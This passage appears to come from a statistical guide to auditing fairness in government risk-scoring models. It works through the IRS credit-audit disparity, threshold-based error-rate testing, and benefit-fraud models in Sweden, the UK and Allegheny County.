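| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

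When the target was total underpayment, Black claimants had the lower audit rate at every threshold tested, from auditing 0.1% of claimants to auditing 3%. Changing the target reversed the gap.

Ranking returns by true overclaimed credits mostly selects people who claimed a child they were not entitled to claim, an error found in 80% of the selected returns. This error is more common among Black claimants, probably in part because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. Ranking by true total underpayment mostly selects people who hid business income, some of whom earned far too much to qualify for the credit. The largest underpayers of this kind are disproportionately not Black. Because credits are capped, ranking by overclaimed credits gives these people too little priority, however much income they hid.

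The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so the study cannot prove that this target caused the whole disparity. But public documents describe the main selection program as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated model with that target produced a gap close to the real one. Prediction errors also seem to contribute. The gap is 1.08 points when taxpayers are ranked by true overclaimed credits, 1.75 when they are ranked by predicted overclaimed credits, and 1.96 in the IRS's actual selection. One likely reason is that birth records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which makes it harder to confirm that those claims are valid.

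Each audit would cost more on average if the target changed. The IRS spends about $370 to audit a return with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other returns with this credit. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of the audits, so total costs would rise almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. The extra tax found would more than cover this increase, but the IRS might not have enough trained examiners, at least at first. The choice of target is a policy decision, and a fairness auditor should ask who made it and what alternatives they tested.

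### What the tax agency has done since

In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings, which its own work had confirmed. It promised fewer mail audits of tax credits and said it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. It also announced two pilots of new selection methods and committed to publishing the results.

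The IRS opened 86,521 audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax inspector general. The IRS probably audited fewer honest claimants as a result. But the cut alone does not show that selection became fairer, because reducing audits by the same proportion for every racial group would leave the ratio between their audit rates unchanged.

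The IRS has also changed how it selects returns, introducing a new scoring model in 2024. Of two pilots, one uses machine learning to find all kinds of errors in credit claims, and the other examines business expenses, following the Stanford-led study's finding about hidden income. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that the IRS had been taking too many returns from some categories and now shifts its selection towards the most productive cases as the filing season goes on.

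TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goals for reducing the racial disparity, although the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. The IRS still estimates race from names and addresses. Details about fathers are also still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants than for white ones. GAO found that some risk scores differed by sex and had not been updated since 2001. GAO listed all six of its recommendations as open, and its latest progress notes date from January 2025.

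Staff cuts have since made the work harder. Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that the IRS lost 27% of its enforcement and collection staff, and that its revenue from audits fell by 35% in fiscal year 2025. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the research group that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Officials warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training selection models, FedScoop reported. If the cuts extend to the random audits, the IRS will find it harder to measure whether the disparity has shrunk.

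## Testing the gap across thresholds

Once an auditor has outcomes for a representative sample and knows which group each person belongs to, the test takes six steps:

1. Fix the thresholds to test: the one the agency plans to use and those that plausible changes in staffing would bring.
2. At each threshold, report each group's wrongful flags, missed cases and error rates, with the ratios and differences between groups.
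3. Attach an interval to every ratio and difference.
4. Compare the gap with a tolerance that the agency stated before anyone saw the results.
5. Look for the cause of any gap.
6. Repeat the test after launch.

The examples below use false positive rates, the main measure for a fraud check. A support model needs the same steps with false negative rates.

### Fixing the thresholds in advance

Suppose the office that serves groups A and B has staff for 260 checks, which puts its threshold at 40%. Its budget plans range from 100 to 600 checks, which correspond to thresholds of 60% and 20%. A threshold of 10% would require 1,200 checks, which might become realistic if the office replaced inspections with automated letters. The auditor writes down all four thresholds and names 40% as the main test before calculating anything.

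An agency that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can often find one that passes. If the audit allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between false positive rates, the example model fails at a threshold of 40% and passes at 60%. The agency could submit the model at 60% and return to 40% after the audit.

An audit at a single staffing level can miss a gap even more easily when the gap changes direction, as it does for groups C and D between 260 and 590 checks. With staff for 336 checks, the office would check everyone who scores at least 40%, plus a random 76 of the 330 people who score 20%. The false positive rate would then be 11.7% in both groups, so an audit at only that staffing level would find no gap, although hiring or losing a few inspectors would create one.

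### Intervals for groups A and B

Suppose *a* of the *m* honest people in one group receive wrongful flags, and *b* of the *n* honest people in the other. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

At a threshold of 60%, the standard error of the log of the ratio is √(1/32 − 1/819 + 1/8 − 1/889), or 0.392. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.769, and *e* to that power is 2.16. The 95% interval for the ratio, 4.34, therefore runs from 4.34/2.16 = 2.0 to 4.34 × 2.16 = 9.4.

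| Threshold | Wrongful flags, A and B | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 and 8 | 4.3 (2.0 to 9.4) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 40% | 104 and 32 | 3.5 (2.4 to 5.2) | 9.1 (6.5 to 11.7) |
| 20% | 264 and 144 | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.4) | 16.0 (12.0 to 20.1) |
| 10% | 534 and 414 | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) | 18.6 (14.0 to 23.3) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap at any of these thresholds, since no interval for the ratio includes 1. But the ratio at 60% is very uncertain, mainly because it depends on only eight wrongful flags in B. With six, it would be 5.8. The data show that the ratio is higher at 60% than at 10%, but give little reason to think it is higher at 60% than at 40%.

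These intervals assume that the 2,000 people are a random sample from a larger caseload and that the agency knows all their outcomes. If the agency checked only some outcomes and weighted the results, the intervals would be wider.

### Proving a violation and screening for one

An interval that excludes zero shows that a gap exists, but not that it is too large. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) therefore start from a tolerance fixed in advance and distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. Certifying requires strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, because a false finding can harm the agency. Screening accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real problems.

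For certification, the auditor calculates a lower bound on the true gap at, say, 95% confidence. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor declares a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is evidence of a gap but not of an excessive one. If it is zero, the data do not establish a gap in that direction, though one may still exist.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the gap between A and B is 6.9 points at a threshold of 40%, so the model violates the tolerance. At 60% the bound is 1.8 points, so the auditor cannot declare a violation. The bound depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the agency had outcomes for only a tenth as many people, and the model had wrongly flagged 10 of 82 honest members of A and 3 of 89 in B. At 40% the gap would still be 8.8 points, but the lower bound would be only about 2 points. The auditor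 could not declare a violation but would have good reason to collect more data.

These bounds use the usual bell-curve approximation. Tang and colleagues instead use empirical likelihood, which finds the weights on the observed cases that best fit each possible gap, without assuming the data have a particular shape. They prove that, in large samples, the certification test wrongly declares a violation 5% of the time if the true gap equals the tolerance, and almost never if it is smaller. Their screening tests allow more false alarms when the true gap equals the tolerance. With a cruder screen, an auditor would investigate whenever the estimated gap exceeds 5 points. If the true gap were exactly 5 points, this would raise a false alarm about half the time.

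Failing to prove a violation should not count as approval. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method, certifies a model as fair if the interval for the gap includes zero. This rewards agencies for collecting little data. With 5 wrongful flags among 41 honest members of group A and 2 among 44 in group B, the interval runs from about −4 to 19 percentage points, so the model would be certified despite an estimated gap of nearly 8 points.

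Before launch, it makes more sense to require the agency to show that the gap is below the tolerance. The agency could do so at a threshold of 60%, because the 95% upper bound on the gap is 4.2 points, but it could not do so with the small sample.

Statistical methods cannot determine what tolerance to accept. Accepting 5 points means accepting up to five more wrongful flags per 100 honest people in one group than in the other, and someone with the authority to set the tolerance should justify it. An agency that checks as few people as Caf does needs either a much smaller tolerance or an additional limit on the ratio.

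### The four-fifths rule

Many auditors take their tolerance from the four-fifths (80%) rule described earlier, which US employment law applies to the shares of applicants an employer selects from each group. Software developers have since applied the same number to other measures. Camp notes that some popular fairness toolkits require the ratio between groups' error rates to be between 80% and 125%, and cites critics who call this borrowing "epistemic trespassing".

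The number has no special meaning for error rates. The example model fails the test on false positive rates at all four thresholds, even though its score is calibrated and both groups face the same threshold. A tolerance set for hiring rates also may not suit false positive rates, because a hiring rate measures how often people get something they want, while a false positive rate measures how often people who did nothing wrong are harmed.

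The rule also ignores sample size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that the rule can miss real disparities and suggest ones that do not exist. If two groups of 889 honest people each have a true false positive rate of 3.6%, the ratio of their observed rates will fall outside the permitted range in about a third of audits by chance alone. If an agency wrongly flags 40% of one group of 100,000 honest people and 48% of another group of the same size, the ratio is 0.83 and the model passes, although the second group has 8,000 more wrongful flags.

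An auditor can still report the ratio and say whether it meets the rule, since readers may expect it. The decision should rest on comparing an interval with a tolerance chosen for the particular use.

### Measures that leave out the threshold

Developers often summarise a model with a number that doesn't depend on a threshold, most commonly the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random person with the problem scores higher than a random person without it, counting ties as half. In the example, an honest member of group A is 3.5 times as likely as an honest member of group B to be wrongly flagged at a threshold of 40%, although the AUC is 77% within A and 72% within B. A reader who saw only the AUCs might conclude that the model serves both groups about equally well, or serves A slightly better.

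A high AUC for the whole population can hide higher miss rates in some groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, cite a study of chest X-ray models that missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even when the overall AUC was above 90%.

Cross-AUC measures how often people with the problem in one group outrank people without it in the other. A member of A with the problem outranks a member of B without it 86% of the time, but a member of B with the problem outranks a member of A without it only 61% of the time. Cross-AUC therefore detects the difference between the groups, but its value is the same whether the office makes 100 checks or 1,200.

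The group with the higher average score can have the lower false positive rate. Honest members of D have a higher average score than honest members of C (12.9% against 11.2%), but at a threshold of 40% the false positive rate is 6.8% in D and 9.6% in C. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the mismatch between the gap in average scores and the gap in false positive rates can be almost as large as possible. If everyone in one group scores 41% and everyone in another scores 39%, the averages are only 2 points apart, but a threshold of 40% flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If the scores are 50% and 90%, the averages are 40 points apart, but the same threshold flags everyone in both groups.

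Such measures are useful for comparing models before an agency has chosen a threshold, and for finding groups in which a model ranks people badly. They cannot replace a table of error rates at the thresholds the agency may use.

### Small combined groups

A model may treat women and migrants acceptably on average and still flag migrant women far too often. Auditors therefore test combined groups, but these quickly become small. If the model wrongly flags 5 of the 40 honest members of a combined group, the rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 26%. At the 40% threshold, the model wrongly flags 8% of honest people across groups A and B, so the combined group's true rate could be lower than that or more than three times as high. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses "resolution limit" for the point at which the uncertainty exceeds the disparity.

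An auditor can estimate before the test how large a gap the sample could show. When a group of *n* honest people is compared with a much larger one, and the false positive rate is about *p*, the smallest gap that a standard test would find four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 8%, the smallest detectable gap is 12 points for a group with 40 honest people. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 230 honest people. For false negative rates, *n* is the number of people in the group who have the problem, which is usually much smaller.

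Roy and colleagues tested a fairness audit on simulated patients, with 16 diseases and 15 characteristics such as income and insurance. The size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often the audit found it statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the sample could detect. They warn that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. Auditors should therefore publish the smallest detectable gap for each group, and describe a group whose gap is below that limit as untested instead of fair.

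Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs separate tests on 20 groups that the model treats fairly, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an audit flags. The auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 2 × 5%/20 and so on. The auditor then finds the largest *p*-value that falls below its limit and flags that group and every group with a smaller *p*-value. Tang, Xie and Zhu's guarantee for combining this procedure with their certification test covers only groups that do not overlap, so it would not apply to an audit of both women and migrant women.

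Some combined groups are large enough for a clear answer. In the COMPAS data, the earlier method from Tang and colleagues showed that the tool labeled Black men under 25 high-risk significantly more often than average. This result concerns selection rates and does not show how many of the labels were wrong.

### Calibration close to the threshold

When an audit finds a gap, the auditor needs to know whether the score overstates one group's risk, whether officials use a lower threshold for that group, or whether its members simply have more high scores.

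To test the score, the auditor compares people in each group who score at or just above the threshold. At the 40% threshold in the example, 48 of the 120 such people in A and 16 of the 40 in B have the problem. That is 40% in both groups, so people who are only just flagged have the same risk in each. If only 36 of the 120 in A had the problem, or 30%, the score would overstate risk in A, and its members would in effect face a lower threshold. Calibration averaged over the whole scale can hide this error, so Roy and colleagues also report the worst-calibrated part of the scale for each group.

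Small samples are again a problem. With 120 people in one group and 40 in the other, the margin of error for the difference is 17.5 points, so this audit could easily miss a 10-point difference. Including people with higher scores would add data but also let infra-marginality distort the comparison. Pooling several months of checks is better, provided the model has not changed.

### The robust outcome test

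Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test checks for double standards using only each group's selection rate and precision. If officials select one group more often but with lower precision, the test suggests that they applied a lower threshold to that group.

The reasoning depends on the monotone likelihood ratio, under which the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, and flags at least as precise, at any shared threshold. Suppose A has the higher base rate. If the test points to A, then A's flags are less precise than B's. That couldn't happen if A's threshold were the same as B's or stricter, so A's threshold must be lower. If the test points to B, then B has the higher selection rate. That couldn't happen if B's threshold were the same as A's or stricter, so B's threshold must be lower. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know which group has the higher base rate.

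The table applies the test to the example with different pairs of thresholds.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Flagged, A and B | Precision, A and B | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% and 6% | 48% and 47% | Inconclusive |
| 20% | 40% | 40% and 6% | 34% and 47% | Lower bar for A |
| 40% | 20% | 20% and 20% | 48% and 28% | Inconclusive |
| 60% | 20% | 8% and 20% | 60% and 28% | Lower bar for B |

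When the agency uses a threshold of 40% for A and 20% for B, the test misses the difference because the selection rates are equal. B has so few high scores that the lower threshold only brings its selection rate up to A's. In simulations based on real data, Gaebler and Goel found that the test gave a conclusive result less often when base rates were further apart.

An inconclusive result can thus mean either that there is no double standard or that the test missed one. The test also does not measure how large a double standard is. Even so, its results were conclusive for most of the 56 California police agencies that Gaebler and Goel examined. It indicated discrimination in searches of Black people at 33 agencies and of Hispanic people at 32. An ordinary outcome test, which compares only how often searches succeed, would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people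 on weaker evidence than Black people.

The test requires the likelihood ratio to be at least roughly monotone. Modest departures from this rarely led to a wrong verdict in the simulations, but the test can fail when one group is much easier to assess than the other, as with C and D. The test also requires officials to become more likely to act as risk rises and to be similarly sensitive to risk in both groups, though they need not follow an exact threshold.

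Recorded outcomes must also be unbiased. The US tax agency counts unanswered letters as errors, which can raise a group's apparent precision and hide a lower threshold for that group. The proof also covers raw, unadjusted selection rates. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts the test to academic peer review, adjusts for differences between papers and uses later measures of success as a proxy for quality. It does not claim that the formal guarantee still holds after either change. A benefit auditor who adjusts for household type, or uses overpayment as a proxy for fraud, should be equally cautious.

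When software applies one written threshold to everyone, the auditor already knows that the threshold is the same for every group. The test is more useful at the next stage, when officials decide which flagged people to check. The auditor compares how often officials check flagged people in each group and how often those checks find the problem.

### Design choices in Allegheny County

A gap can also come from choices about how to turn scores into flags. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 American Civil Liberties Union study by Marissa Gerchick and co-authors, examined these choices in the Allegheny child-welfare tool. It used county records of reports from 2010 to 2014 and a version of the tool in use in 2021.

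The model predicts each child's risk of removal, and the developers divided the predictions into 20 equal bands. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted risk was in the top 5% of the test data. Fewer than half of the children with this score are removed. Screeners see only the highest score in the household or a label based on it. A household whose children score 5, 10 and 18 can therefore be labelled high-risk even if the report concerns only the child who scored 5.

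When each child kept an individual score, Black and non-Black families had similar shares at nearly every score, but under the household rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households would have been labelled high-risk. Household size does not explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

The county's developers had mostly measured accuracy child by child. Gerchick and co-authors tried six combinations of methods for assigning scores and counting outcomes, and the tool often looked best when measured the developers' way. When measured by household, which is closer to how staff use it, the tool sometimes had a higher false positive rate and larger racial gaps. An auditor should therefore test the flag that officials receive.

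The choice of data also affected the gap. The model used records of whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. Retraining it without these permanent markers barely reduced its accuracy, lowering the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Among reports involving at least five people, retraining narrowed the gap in recommended investigations between Black and other households only from 17.4 points to 15.6.

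The 33% and 20% are selection rates, so they don't show how many labels were wrong. Error rates are also hard to interpret here because the tool can influence which children are removed.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after screeners had the tool. Before its introduction, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send a report for investigation if it involved a Black child than if it involved a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. False positive and false negative rates, judged by later removals, fell for both groups. Two of the three researchers had helped to build the tool, but they examined how decisions changed after its launch, which the ACLU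 study did not.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because the tool can improve on unaided screeners and still produce a larger gap than another design would. An agency that cites the improvement should also show which designs it compared.

In January 2023, US Justice Department lawyers were examining the tool over concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still says the tool is in use.

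### Repeating the test after launch

Allegheny has replaced its model more than once and changed the rules attached to the scores several times. Each change calls for a new test at all the chosen thresholds, as does a large shift in staffing or caseload. Between full tests, an agency can track the gap monthly.

Roy and colleagues tested a common monitoring method called CUSUM, which adds up departures from the expected gap and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. At their standard limit, it raised 27 false alarms and missed 8 real shifts. Whether it failed depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease, so a limit that worked for one population did not work for another. An agency should set the limit using its own records from a stable period and report how often that limit would have raised a false alarm during the period. It also needs to continue its random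 checks to track the error rates.

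## Three benefit-fraud models under test

Sweden, the United Kingdom and Amsterdam have each run a benefit-fraud model on real claimants, and enough figures are public for outsiders to repeat part of the test. They still have to work out the gaps between groups from samples and ratios, and some of the results differ from the agencies' conclusions.

### Sweden: parents who stay home with a sick child

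The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used its model to decide which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. In 2018 the agency's supervisory body, the ISF, concluded that the model did not treat groups equally. The agency rejected this conclusion. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the ISF's data, which the agency had refused to release. The data cover 6,129 claimants investigated in 2017, of whom the agency picked 1,047 at random and 5,082 using the model.

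The randomly selected cases show how often each group makes mistakes, and the cases selected by the model show whom it flagged and how often the flags were correct. The table gives the first group's rate divided by the second's.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | About 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
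| No degree and degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

To calculate false positive rates, Lighthouse Reports had to estimate how many people in each group had claimed correctly. Men were 43.94% of the random sample, so it assumed that they were also 43.94% of the year's 977,730 claimants, or about 429,600 people. It then used the random sample to estimate how many of these men had claimed correctly. An error in the total number of claimants would not affect the ratio between two groups' rates, because the total cancels out, but an error in the random sample would.

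Like the French model, the Swedish model flagged very few claimants. Its rate was about 0.5%, so the rates for women and men could not have differed by as much as 5 percentage points.

The results for women are the most troubling. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model flagged them more often and its flags were less often correct. Under the robust outcome test, this combination is a sign of a lower cut-off for women. If the agency used one cut-off for everyone, the scores probably overstated women's risk. The scores could also have been worse at identifying who had made mistakes among women than among men. This happened with groups C and D, which had the same base rate, but the group flagged more often had less precise flags.

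The random sample contained only about 590 women and 460 men. With a mistake rate near 20%, the margin of error for the difference between their rates is about 5 points, so women may make somewhat more or fewer mistakes than men. But a higher mistake rate among women would not explain the lower precision of their flags, because under Camp's conditions flags are at least as precise for the group with the higher rate.

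People of foreign background were also flagged more often, but a larger share of their flags were correct. A calibrated score with a single threshold produces the same pattern in groups A and B. Lighthouse Reports objects that the model flagged people of foreign background out of proportion to their share of the mistakes in the random sample. A calibrated score would do this too. Group A has 62% of the people with the problem but receives 77% of the flags at a threshold of 40%, because its members have more of the high scores.

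An honest person of foreign background was still 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as an honest person of Swedish background, and the agency would need to justify that. The ratios suggest that the model was harder on women than their risk warranted, but alone they do not show the same for people of foreign background. An auditor would need the scores to settle this, and the agency has not released them. The data are from 2017, and the model may have changed since.

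### Why the model passed the Swedish agency's own test

After the ISF's report, the agency designed a fairness procedure with three steps:

1. Compare each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
2. For groups that failed, compare their share of the people selected with their share of the correct flags. A difference of more than 10 points is another failure.
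3. If a group fails both steps, the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The agency confirmed that it uses this procedure but would not release any results, so Lighthouse Reports applied the first two steps to the 2017 data. Only one group, people with a degree, failed the first step, because its share had halved. Every group passed the second step, so the agency could have kept the model unchanged.

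The limits are lenient. Women were 56% of the random sample. If the model selects them at 1.5 times the rate for men, they make up about 66% of the people selected, far short of a doubling or a 30-point rise. For men's share to halve, from 44% to 22%, the model would have to select women at about 2.8 times the rate for men. The 30-point limit is even looser, because no group's share can rise by that much, whatever its size, unless the model selects its members at more than 3.4 times the rate for everyone else.

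The first step can also give conflicting results for the same disparity. The group with a degree failed and the group without one passed, although both results describe the same gap. A small group's share can double more easily than a large group's, so the result depends on group size as well as on how the model treats people.

Women passed the first step, so the procedure would never have examined the lower precision of their flags. They would have passed the second step too, because precision was only 1.08 times as high for men as for women. It has to be about 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other for a group's share of the correct flags to differ from its share of all flags by 10 points. Neither step measures how often the model flags honest people, and the procedure does not test combined groups, such as women of foreign background.

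The agency told Lighthouse Reports that being wrongly selected more often is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. But by then the claimant has already been investigated. The agency also defended the model as more accurate than random selection. That may well be true, but a model can be more accurate overall and still overstate one group's risk.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the benefits agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

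The agency said it had withdrawn the model to check whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It also said it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. If a parent claims for a day that the employer recorded as worked, the mismatch is evidence about that claim, while a risk score only reflects claims that resemble it. Matching can also produce errors, for example if employers record some workers' absences badly, so the new checks need their own audit.

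### United Kingdom: requests for an advance

In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a fairness assessment of its model for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments to people waiting for their first benefit. The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups on two measures:

- *Risking disparity* compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's requests that the model refers to an official.
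- *Outcome disparity* compares precision. A referral counts as correct if the official then refuses the advance.

DWP compares each group with the largest group on two rates: how often the model refers requests and how often officials find fraud. It divides the group's rate by the largest group's and calls the ratio "notable" if it falls outside the four-fifths range of 0.80 to 1.25. If both ratios are above 1, or both are below 1, DWP takes this as a sign of a "good" outcome, because the model refers more requests from groups where officials find more fraud.

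When one group is referred more often than another but its referrals are correct less often, the model may be setting a lower bar for referring that group. DWP found this pattern for every age group above 44. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for these groups and decided to retrain it. It nevertheless found minimal concern about discrimination and kept the model running.

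The assessment does not say how often the model refers genuine claimants in each group. The two ratios nearly supply the answer. Let *R* be the ratio of referrals, *k* the ratio of correct referrals and *p* the precision in the comparison group. The share of requests wrongly referred is the selection rate times one minus the precision, so the ratio of wrongful referrals per request scored is

*R* × (1 − *kp*)/(1 − *p*)

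Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 10% of those referrals are correct, so 18 are wrongful. For non-UK nationals, *R* is 2.27 and *k* is 0.97, so the model refers 45.4 of every 1,000 requests and 9.7% of those referrals are correct. The other 41 are wrongful, 2.28 times as many as for UK nationals.

DWP has not published *p*, so the table gives the result for three possible values. The comparison groups are people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants and people who reported no illness.

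| Group | Referrals (*R*) | Correct referrals (*k*) | Wrongful referrals, *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | 53 | 59 | 87 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
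| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

On these estimates, non-UK nationals are wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, whatever the precision. The ratio is exactly 2.27 if precision is equal for both groups, and the measured difference in precision was not statistically significant. The figure for people aged 66 and over is based on 0.1% of the requests, because few people that age can claim Universal Credit.

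At each of the three precisions, wrongful referrals are between 1.3 and 1.6 times as common among claimants aged 16 to 24 as in the comparison group. DWP considered the two ratios for this age group consistent because both are above 1, but a genuine request from the group is more likely to lead to a referral than that verdict suggests.

### The missing precision

Couples received a "good" rating because the model referred them 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and their referrals were 0.24 times as likely to be correct. But if the share of single claimants' referrals that are correct (*p*) is above about 21%, couples are wrongly referred more often than single claimants. The two groups' rates of wrongful referral are equal when 0.83 × (1 − 0.24*p*) = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 0.17/0.80, or about 0.21.

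Other official figures suggest that precision is probably lower than this. DWP estimates that fraud and error account for between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it pays in advances, or at most 7.5%. It also reports that referred requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a control sample. If the control sample represents all requests, and the share of requests that are fraudulent is similar to the share of money lost to fraud and error, precision is at most about 22% (2.9 × 7.5%). At the midpoint of DWP's range, it would be about 11%.

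Even then the rating is hard to defend. At a precision of 10%, given equal numbers of requests from each group, the model refers 83 couples for every 100 single claimants. Only 2 of the 83 referrals are correct, compared with 10 of the 100. Couples face nearly as many wrongful referrals as single claimants, while the model finds a fifth as much fraud among them. DWP's test checks only whether the ratios fall on the same side of 1, not how far each is from it.

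DWP says its control sample combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP samples both kinds at the same rate, which would make the control sample representative. It can't mean half of each, because referred requests would then make up half the control sample and could be at most twice as likely to be fraudulent as the sample as a whole. DWP reports a figure of 2.9 times.

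On that reading, the sample also gives a rough rate of missed cases, because the share of all fraud that the model finds is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. DWP withholds the number of referrals, but the ratio for the oldest claimants limits how high it can be. The model refers their requests at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. Since it cannot refer more than 100% of the oldest claimants' requests, it refers at most 1/49.24, or about 2%, of requests from people aged 35 to 44, and at most 6% from any other age group up to 65. If it refers 3% of all requests, it finds about 9% of the fraudulent ones and misses about 91%.

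In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department's top official disclosed that the model had led staff to reject around 7,000 requests in three years and had directly saved less than £5.0 million. Schofield (2025) added in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no formal random programme for measuring fraud in advances. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year. If the model refers 2% of a million requests, about 12% of the referrals are correct. It would have to refer fewer than about 11,000 requests a year for precision to exceed 21%. The department could settle the question by publishing the number of referrals in each group and the number of advances refused.

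DWP urges caution about all comparisons between groups because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Someone who claims to be a single 20-year-old may be neither. This affects the precision figures, which count fraudulent requests under the identity the fraudster gave. It affects wrongful referrals less, because they fall on genuine claimants, whose details are mostly true. DWP's objection is therefore a reason to report wrongful referrals.

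DWP found a median delay of one day for referred requests that officials approved. That is a minor harm for most people but a more serious one for someone with no money for food. The figure leaves out genuine claimants whose requests officials wrongly refused. The fairness measures count those refusals as correct referrals, which makes the model look more precise than it is.

### What has followed the British assessment

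DWP tested the model for only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, which was age. It uses answers to its equality questions only if at least 70% of a group has responded, and too few referred claimants had done so. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). In April 2026 the model was still in use and had yet to be retrained.

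The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and closed the case in August 2026. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the department showed the IMA confidential information, including evidence that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. That rules out one form of direct discrimination but does not explain why the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, since other details of a claim can be related to nationality. Similarly, the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers far more often than others even though it did not know taxpayers' race.

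The department had planned to describe the retraining in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) concerns that assessment. The letter is dated 10 July 2026, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September.

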